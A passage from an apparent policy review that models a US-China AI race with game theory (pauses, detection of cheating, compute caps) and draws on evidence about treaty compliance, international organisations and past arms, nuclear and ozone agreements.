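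Racing also raises a state's chance of winning. The size of this boost is *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85) and *σ* measures how uncertain the result is. If a state's chance of winning is *P* when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

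*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*)(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

For two evenly matched states (*P* = 0.5), the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Only mutual racing is stable | Both mutual racing and mutual pausing are stable | Only mutual pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
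| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. States find it easier to pause when the loser of the race keeps more or when luck affects the result more, because the extra speed from racing is then worth less.

A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. An example is when *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, *C* is 2 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The follower races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning, and it would stop only if *C* rose to about 3.6. If the two states were level, a *C* of 2 would make mutual restraint stable. A large American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

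Much of the result depends on the 15% risk. The paper bases this figure on surveys of AI researchers and notes that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, mutual pausing between the evenly matched states in the first row of the table would become stable only at a *C* of about 2.9, instead of 1.6.

The meaning of "pause" matters even more. When both states pause in this model, they keep racing, but more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe, and one of them still wins. This is much easier for a government to accept than a ban with no end date.

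Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the new government institutes for AI safety. This evidence shows that more people are worried. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and we can't infer from any of this evidence whether the leaders who would decide put *C* at 0.5 or 5.

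### Playing the game again and again

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two countries repeatedly play the game in the first table, without the catastrophe. Each restrains itself until it finds out that the other has raced, and then races forever.

How well this threat works depends on how much governments care about the future. The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of one point in the next round. At *δ* = 0.9, 10 points next round are worth 9 now.

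Suppose cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds. The cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. The first *k* rounds carry a share 1 − *δ*ᵏ of the total weight, and all later rounds carry *δ*ᵏ, so the cheater averages

5(1 − *δ*ᵏ) + 1 × *δ*ᵏ = 5 − 4*δ*ᵏ

An honest country's payoff averages 3, while a cheating country's averages 5 − 4*δ*ᵏ, where *δ* is the discount factor and *k* is the number of rounds before the other side notices. Restraint holds only if the honest payoff is at least as high, which requires *δ*ᵏ to be at least 0.5. The discount factor must therefore be at least 0.5 if the other side notices after one round, about 0.79 if it takes three rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes 12.

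Slow detection therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, just as impatience does. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.9 per month can sustain restraint if cheating is detected within six months, but not if detection takes seven. Annual inspections would be too infrequent for them, even if their interests and honesty stayed the same.

Agreements are harder to keep when leaders expect a breakthrough soon, because the discount factor also accounts for the chance that the game ends. If leaders think there is a one-in-five chance each month that somebody wins the AI race for good, their discount factor cannot exceed 0.8, and cheating has to be detected within three months for an agreement to hold.

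The example favors cooperation by assuming that cheating brings no lasting lead. Both countries get 1 once the cheater's rival responds. If a few months of secret work left the cheater permanently ahead, the punishment would hurt less, and detection would have to be even faster to deter cheating. Repeating the game also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each country expects the other to race in every round, racing in every round is the best reply.

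### Five conditions that are said to block cooperation

Dasdan uses the same theory to argue for pessimism. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and compares the AI race with companies that turn higher productivity into more output instead of shorter working hours. It calls a problem a "structural tragedy" when it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent actors each control their own choice.
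2. Each can restrain itself or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all restrained themselves than if all pressed ahead.
5. Enforcement is very difficult, because no authority stands above the actors, or because they cannot check on each other or make believable promises.

Ice hockey players once faced a similar problem with helmets. Each player had a slight edge without one, so they played bareheaded, though all would have been safer if everyone had worn one. The league solved this by requiring helmets, but no comparable authority exists above the United States and China.

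Conditions 3 and 4 together guarantee that everyone pressing ahead is the only stable outcome of a single round. Earlier versions of the paper also claimed to prove that the failure would persist over time, but the November 2026 revision treats persistence only as a hypothesis.

The revised paper adds an exact test for repeated play. Suppose each act of cheating sets off an alarm with probability *ψ*, there are no false alarms, and everyone races forever after an alarm. Cooperation holds if (1 − *δ*)*G* ≤ *δψv*, where *δ* is the discount factor, *G* is the gain from cheating for one round, and *v* is the gain from mutual restraint over mutual racing. In the running example, *G* and *v* are both 2, so the alarm needs to catch only one act of cheating in four if *δ* is 0.8, and one in nine if *δ* is 0.9. Dasdan does not estimate these quantities for AI, so the test cannot show that cooperation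 would fail.

The paper also scores how severe each problem is. Dasdan grades every condition from low to extreme, gives the grades values from 10 to 10,000, and takes the geometric mean of those values. Governance of future AI systems at or beyond human level scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs each score 1,000. The scores are less precise than they look, because the grades are one person's judgement and moving a single condition by one grade changes the score by a factor of about 1.6. A larger benefit from mutual restraint also raises the severity score, although by Dasdan's own test it makes cooperation easier.

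The main question is whether AI meets condition 3. Dasdan argues that a developer must speed up whether or not its rivals slow down, to gain a decisive lead if they do and to survive if they don't. But if the danger is great enough, racing alone is worse than joint restraint, so condition 3 fails and the game is a stag hunt. Dasdan accepts that this is an open question. The paper names evidence that would count against its view of AI, such as a verified, voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers.

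### A pause with a time limit

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long a pause could last if both countries can cheat in secret and monitoring costs money. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. This is because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer ideas spread as the gap closes.

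Gan calculates the payoffs from assumed values for survival, control over the future, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. The assumed risk is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. In the resulting prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races.

Monitoring has to pass two tests:

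- *It must deter.* A cheater who is caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Monitoring is strong enough when the chance of being caught brings the average value of cheating down to 2.5. With *w* months in which a response would still help, inspectors need to be able to uncover cheating at a rate of at least 0.383/*w* per month.
- *It must be affordable.* Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

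The two limits meet when *w* is 6.9 months. If the countries have less time than that to respond, the monitoring they need costs more than the agreement is worth.

The longer a pause in AI development lasts, the less time each country has to respond if the other starts cheating, even if both have complied until then. Both stop making their models more capable, but they keep accumulating chips, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster.

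| Months since the pause began | Months the follower would need to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring (racing is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9. That date is very sensitive to the assumptions:

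| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

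The last row shows that an agreement is harder to reach between near equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That rules out an agreement, though halving the cost of monitoring would make one possible again. China's small share of the world's compute is an obstacle to agreeing on a common cap, but it helps here because it gives the United States more time to respond.

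Time runs out because compute grows, so a treaty that limited new data centres as well as training compute would allow more time. A cap on training compute alone, like the one Finke imagines, would not, because unused chips would still accumulate.

Monitoring can deter a country from cheating even if it would probably not catch a cheater in time. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would catch a cheater in time only 32% of the time, but a rational government would not take that risk. To hold the chance of successful cheating to 10%, a government would need a detection rate of 0.19 per month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

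Gan also makes the questionable assumption that the leader is beaten once the follower passes the level at which the leader froze. In the simulation behind the main example, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced level first. If only finishing first counted, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

The second is the level of danger. Gan's simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, twice the 40% used in the payoffs. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating with a race that would probably destroy both countries. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it from cheating. Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation can then hold only from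 month 6.1 to month 10.4. More danger makes restraint easier in the stag hunt, but in this model it also makes the threat against cheating less believable.

Gan says that the inputs are illustrative, and the dates are not forecasts for a real treaty. The useful result is that the visible gap between two countries' models is a poor guide to how long an agreement can last.

### If governments care about relative gains

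So far, the games have assumed that each government cares only about its own payoff. If each also minds falling behind, with Grieco's *k* at 1, the payoff from restraint against a racer in the stag hunt with *q* = 0.2 falls from −4 to −9, because the racer gets 5 points more. Washington would then need to be 75% sure of Beijing's restraint before restraining itself, instead of 33%.

If each government also adds a point for every point by which it leads, its score for racing alone rises from 1 to 6. That beats the 3 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The tipping point is 0.4 of a point for each point of lead, which makes the two scores equal. Scholars who call the AI race a stag hunt therefore have to show that leaders fear catastrophe more than they want to be ahead.

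Gan reaches a similar result by varying how much control each country would win in a race. With equal shares, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Cooperation ends in month 10.8 if the leader would win 55%, and in month 2.9 if it would win 60%. The follower gains less from mutual restraint when it expects a smaller share of control, so it is more tempted to cheat. Negotiators might sustain such an agreement by giving the weaker side something extra.

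### If private firms do the racing

Some leaders of AI companies have stated preferences that fit a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought it would be very hard to enforce such an agreement. Nobody is offering a pause, so neither has had to act on his answer.

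More decision-makers make coordination harder. In the stag hunt with *q* = 0.2, Washington needs at least a one-in-three chance that the other side will hold back. If that depended on all five of a group of companies holding back, and each decided independently, each would have to be about 80% likely to do so. A government that firmly controls its companies removes this problem.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady, slower pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms ignore the harm to everyone else, so they race in some cases where a government that took that harm into account would not.

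The results depend on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would arrive if both firms raced from the point where safety research has kept up with them. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research indefinitely, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are stable. Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader earns 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down alone, so the firms keep racing even though both would be better off at the safe pace.

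If firms can keep new models secret before release, one firm can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can survive only if this period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten it.

*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can never restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But if news travels faster, each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in transparency can destroy cooperation, while a larger improvement would restore it. Fudenberg and Koh wrote both models about firms but think they might also apply to the United States and China.

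Regulating domestic companies can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, a monthly ceiling on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own models if the follower is left out. When the follower is racing too, the same rule raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. Other domestic rules do better. Requiring companies to use 25% of their compute for safety, taken from what they use to serve customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%.

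### What a model cannot show about real governments

A model can show that a conclusion follows from certain preferences, but not that any government has those preferences. Gan assumes that the two powers rank outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, and Dasdan argues informally that they do. Roussel and colleagues let the harm from losing control vary, but cannot establish how large it would be. Nobody has measured how the leaders in Washington and Beijing would weigh a given risk of catastrophe against a given chance of supremacy, and the two may not agree on what the risk is. Experiments can show how human players handle such choices, but not how they would handle them with their country at stake.

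Models that treat a country as a single player leave out much of its politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also plays a game against the other party, on a four-year cycle, and may choose what helps in the next election over what helps the country in 20 years. Most of these models also assume that a country never wrongly concludes that its rival has cheated. Real intelligence agencies raise false alarms, and if countries punish every breach by racing permanently, a single false alarm would end their cooperation forever.

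The models also describe an unusually demanding kind of agreement, in which the countries hold back the most valuable technology either of them has, so the temptation to cheat is large. A channel for reporting incidents has quite different payoffs. A government gains little by staying silent about an accident that could spread to its own systems, and it loses little if its rival stays silent. Even if a pause is a prisoner's dilemma, that doesn't show that smaller tasks are too, and the argument from shared incentives relies mostly on smaller tasks.

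Many of these games have two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs. Two governments with stag hunt payoffs could restrain themselves for decades or race from the first day, depending only on what each expects of the other. Those expectations come from outside the model, such as from what the two governments have said to each other and whether they kept earlier promises.

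## What earlier treaties and organisations achieved between rivals

Governments have signed more than 250,000 international treaties, and how well they have kept them is some guide to what Washington and Beijing could expect of each other. Researchers have measured how often treaties work and how long international organisations last. The average results are discouraging, but the largest studies leave out two-country agreements, so individual cases are also worth examining.

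### Do treaties have the effects that governments intended?

The largest study of this question, led by the Canadian health law scholar Steven Hoffman, took ten years and appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

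These studies measured things as different as pollution and child labour, so to compare them the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to its margin of error. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction.

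*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) also compares four features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as fining or expelling members, seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. This seems to weaken the case for proposals that rely on monitoring, but transparency may matter more in arms treaties than in human rights treaties. A rival that sees a breach of an arms treaty can respond by building weapons of its own, whereas a government that breaks a human rights treaty mostly harms its own citizens, which gives other governments little reason to retaliate.

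Treaties negotiated in small forums did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries, though Poirier suggests this may be because such countries already thought alike. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured soon after signing than when they waited for ratification. Perhaps governments change their behaviour while a negotiation has public attention, and the later legal steps add little.

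These findings only partly support the argument from institutional failure. Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied some treaties too little to tell whether they worked. The study also covered only treaties with more than two members, which excludes most of the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

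### Organisations that close, and organisations that do nothing

International organisations close more often than scholars used to assume. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half closed within two decades.

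That figure overstates the failure of cooperation, because 61 of the 218 had a successor that took over some of their work and 40 merged with another body. The League of Nations counts as dead, for example, although the United Nations replaced it. About 110 organisations, a fifth of all those founded, expired, dissolved or gradually stopped operating without a successor.

An organisation's subject affected its chances of survival. If mergers and successions count as survival, security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely to close in a given period as economic ones, while technical and scientific bodies were about half as likely. There was a similar contrast around the First World War. Both security organisations that existed in 1914 were gone by 1929, compared with only two of the 19 technical ones. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, survived both world wars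 and still exists.

This supports Mitrany's idea of starting with technical tasks, with one important exception. In 1882 European states founded a conference to standardise railway carriages so that trains could cross borders. Its work was technical, but armies moved by rail, and France and Germany competed for control of it. The conference was deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938. Efforts to standardise AI models could fail in the same way if armies come to depend on them.

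Outside shocks such as wars are a leading reason international organisations collapse, according to *What Kills International Organizations?*. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's collapse, but that when a region's dominant power leaves, the remaining members may reform the organisation and keep it going.

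An organisation can also survive without achieving its aim. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed to free trade among their members. Gray used a standard economic model to predict how much each group of countries would trade, given the size of their economies, the distances between them, and ties such as a common language. An organisation that had stopped operating counted as dead, and one that still operated while its members traded less than predicted counted as a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

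The Arab Maghreb Union shows how rivalry can keep an organisation's members from meeting. It stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. Algeria called a summit in 2001, but Morocco's foreign minister stayed away, and the members did not all meet again until 2012.

The 38% is a rough figure. The model predicts typical trade, so some groups will fall below the prediction however well their organisations work. Gray's measure also doesn't count useful work outside trade. The West African community ECOWAS, for example, did little for trade but built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

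Gray finds that organisations are more likely to stay active if they can attract good staff and if the staff can act without asking the member states each time. An international AI body would have trouble with both, because it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government wants an independent official to decide what its companies may build.

Large organisations last longer (28% of global bodies have closed, compared with 41% of regional ones), but Hoffman's team found that treaties from small forums achieve more. Both can be true, because members have little reason to leave or close an organisation that requires little of them.

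### Why good compliance can mean little

In the early 1990s several legal scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that governments usually keep their treaty promises without the threat of punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances, and recommended helping governments to comply.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but denied that this made enforcement unnecessary. They compared treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample of those that governments could have made.

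Suppose ten states promise to cut their pollution by 10%. Seven had already planned to do so, two do it because of the treaty, and one breaks its promise. Compliance is 90%, but the treaty changed the behaviour of only two states. Suppose another ten states promise a cut of 50% and manage only 30%, but would have cut nothing without the treaty. None of them complied, yet the second treaty had a much larger effect.

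Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are, because hard problems tend to produce weak treaties. Hoffman's team found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that nobody will punish them. However, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that treaties constrain states after they join, as well as attracting states that are already willing to comply.

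Downs and colleagues use a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. In it, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country knows that cheating would bring two rounds of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern follows from the same reasoning as the repeated games between two AI powers.

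The history of trade rules fits this pattern. Under the original trade agreement of 1947, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, under which retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. The United States accepted this system but later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in 2019, too few remained to hear cases. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing.

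### Six agreements compared

The cases below all involved rival powers, and governments gave up very different things in them.

| Agreement | What the main parties wanted | What others could check | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Relief from the cost of battleships | How many large ships each navy had, but not their exact weight | Japan rejected its lower limit and left at the end of 1936 |
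| US-Soviet missile agreements (from 1972) | A predictable balance at lower cost | Launchers, by satellite; later also missiles, by inspection | Accusations of cheating, new weapons and worse relations |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The superpowers: fewer nuclear states. Others: civilian nuclear technology | Nuclear material that states declared | Still in force, but North Korea left in 2003 |
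| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Washington: a ban on weapons it had already renounced. Moscow: a public ban while it kept its own programme | Almost nothing | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Protection of the ozone layer | Production and trade of certain chemicals | Still in force |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran: an end to sanctions. The others: a longer path to a bomb | Enrichment and stocks of uranium, by inspection | The United States withdrew in 2018 |

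### Warships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty required substantial concessions from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. They scrapped battleships, cancelled others under construction, and accepted fixed ratios between their fleets. Leicht attributes the treaty to British poverty and American indifference.

They also broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Downs and colleagues report that a Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20% larger than announced. (They also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, 95% heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired.) The United States missed most of Japan's breaches. Detection also deters cheating only if someone is prepared to respond, and domestic politics kept the United States from responding to the breaches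 it knew about.

Navies also moved their competition to ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them. A cap on the compute used to train AI models would similarly tempt companies to improve their algorithms or use more compute when models answer questions.

The first American and Soviet agreements on long-range missiles did little to constrain either country. In 1972 the two countries froze their land-based launchers, which satellites could count, at about the existing number. But one missile can carry several warheads, and both countries kept adding them. A second agreement, in 1979, would have allowed their total nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The US Senate never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

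Later agreements went much further. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. The 1991 START treaty cut the launchers and bombers it covered by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep agreements made without enforcement, because the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway. That doubt is reasonable for 1991, but in 1987 the Soviet Union was still a hostile nuclear power with a one-party government, and it let American inspectors into its missile bases.

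The ban on intermediate-range missiles lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a missile that violated it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

### Nuclear inspectors

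The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example of rivals working together for decades. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though American security guarantees also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to give up much, however. They kept their own weapons and agreed that other countries should not have any. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for limits on American and Chinese frontier AI, but a better one for joint efforts to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or third countries. Even that would be harder with AI if companies keep publishing their models' weights.

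Inspectors for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally checked the material and sites that states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member. Many states responded by accepting a stronger agreement that gave inspectors wider access, an improvement that a simple count of breaches would not show.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted tight limits on enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States, China and Russia all negotiated the deal with Iran, so rivals could agree on limits to a fourth country's nuclear programme. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67%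 that the deal allowed.

The inspections worked, but the agreement did not survive a change of president. President Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, which made it easier both to conclude and to leave. An AI agreement that depended on one president's signature would have the same weakness.

The deal did prevent a veto from protecting Iran. Any of the main parties could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. It would be much less useful against the United States or China, since neither depends on other countries as Iran did.

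### A ban that nobody could check

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

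In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until scientists defected and President Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme in 1992. A treaty can have almost universal membership and a good official record even though one of its founders broke it for 20 years.

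Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its own defence research. Adding new duties is still difficult. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring companies to screen orders for artificial DNA, but that states will probably struggle to agree on such a requirement.

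Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent for AI because the same people can use the same laboratory for medicine or for weapons, and it is just as hard to tell what software is for. The comparison is weaker for training the largest models, which takes huge data centres that are harder to hide than a laboratory.

### The ozone layer

The world has phased out about 98% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*, and the Montreal Protocol usually gets the credit. Downs and colleagues doubted that the treaty deserved it. They cited economists who had concluded that polluters were willing to make the first cuts anyway, and pointed out that most of those cuts came before ratification.

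That criticism fits the first years better than the later ones. In 1990 members agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had growing economies and would probably have used far more of the chemicals if they had not joined. Members also restricted trade with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost part of its market.

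In 2016 the members, including the United States and China, agreed to phase down a group of replacement chemicals that warm the climate. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an American draft had been ready for years, so governments could move quickly once they were willing.

The protocol shows that the United States and China can both accept a limit with real costs. This limit was easier to accept because no government thought refrigerator coolant would decide the balance of power, and companies had substitutes to sell. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. The fund and the trade restrictions are easier to copy. A small group of states that controlled advanced chips could supply them only to countries that accepted safety rules.

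### Agreements made after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think AI agreements may have to wait for a disaster, and they look at earlier crises to see what makes governments act. Their clearest example of cooperation between rivals followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. Within five months, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had adopted conventions on warning each other of nuclear accidents and helping after them. They could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed.

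An incident channel for AI would do much the same job as the warning convention, but the job would be harder because a laboratory that loses control of an AI model might be able to keep the incident secret. The Soviet government could not hide the Chernobyl accident for long because its radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station.

Their three main case studies turned out very differently:

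- *The financial crisis of 2007–08* destroyed more than $2 trillion in assets. Governments made the G20 their main economic forum, set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers, and agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital. Both the United States and China adopted the rules.
- *WannaCry*, an attack in May 2017, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but very little changed internationally.
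- *COVID-19* killed more than seven million people by official counts and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all. Governments mostly acted alone and competed for vaccines. The later Pandemic Agreement left important commitments on vaccines and funding vague or voluntary.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers, its causes are clear, experts have authority, and suitable institutions already exist. Three cases are too few to test four conditions, and some details don't fit the conclusion. Wilkinson and colleagues write that all the major economies suffered bank failures in 2008, but China's big state-controlled banks did not fail. China adopted the new rules anyway, so the harm apparently doesn't have to be equal. COVID-19 hurt every major power, and the World Health Organization had existed since 1948, but this was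 not enough because the United States and China were blaming each other for the pandemic.

WannaCry is probably the closest of the three to an AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the weak international response to the lack of a body with authority over such attacks, but conflicting interests were at least as important. A group linked to North Korea carried out the attack with a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Powerful governments want to keep such tools, and Werbach makes the same argument about AI. A new institution would not have changed what those governments wanted. In contrast, governments could follow the financial rules just by making their own banks safer, which helped them whatever their rivals did.

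Rivals do not always need a crisis to reach an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their 1972 agreements during a period of better relations, and no single disaster led to the 2016 deal on coolants. Shocks can also destroy cooperation. International organisations ceased to exist at high rates during the world wars and the 1930s, though governments founded many new ones after each war. A serious AI accident could therefore bring the United States and China together, or convince each that the other had attacked it.

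### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many proposals for AI governance borrow from nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so and lists the differences that critics emphasise:

- Nuclear weapons have one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy, so limits on AI would cost far more.
- Governments built the bomb, but private companies lead in AI.
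- AI changes much faster than a treaty organisation can.
- Everyone saw what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about the dangers of AI.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its radiation. Chips are harder to detect, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because people can learn from history what fails and that governments have considered radical ideas before. Hatz chose works that already used nuclear history to advise on AI, so the review can show how scholars use the comparison but not whether their advice is right.

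One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to keep that advantage. One of the works in Hatz's review contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. China would probably see an AI agreement that froze the present American lead in compute much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

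But rough equality may not be enough for AI. The superpowers could tolerate some uncertainty about each other's arsenals because a few hundred hidden missiles would not have saved either of them from retaliation. AI rivals could tolerate less uncertainty if a short lead became decisive, and in Gan's model near equals find restraint harder to sustain. How far the nuclear record applies to AI therefore depends on whether AI gives its owner a lasting advantage, and we cannot determine that from history.

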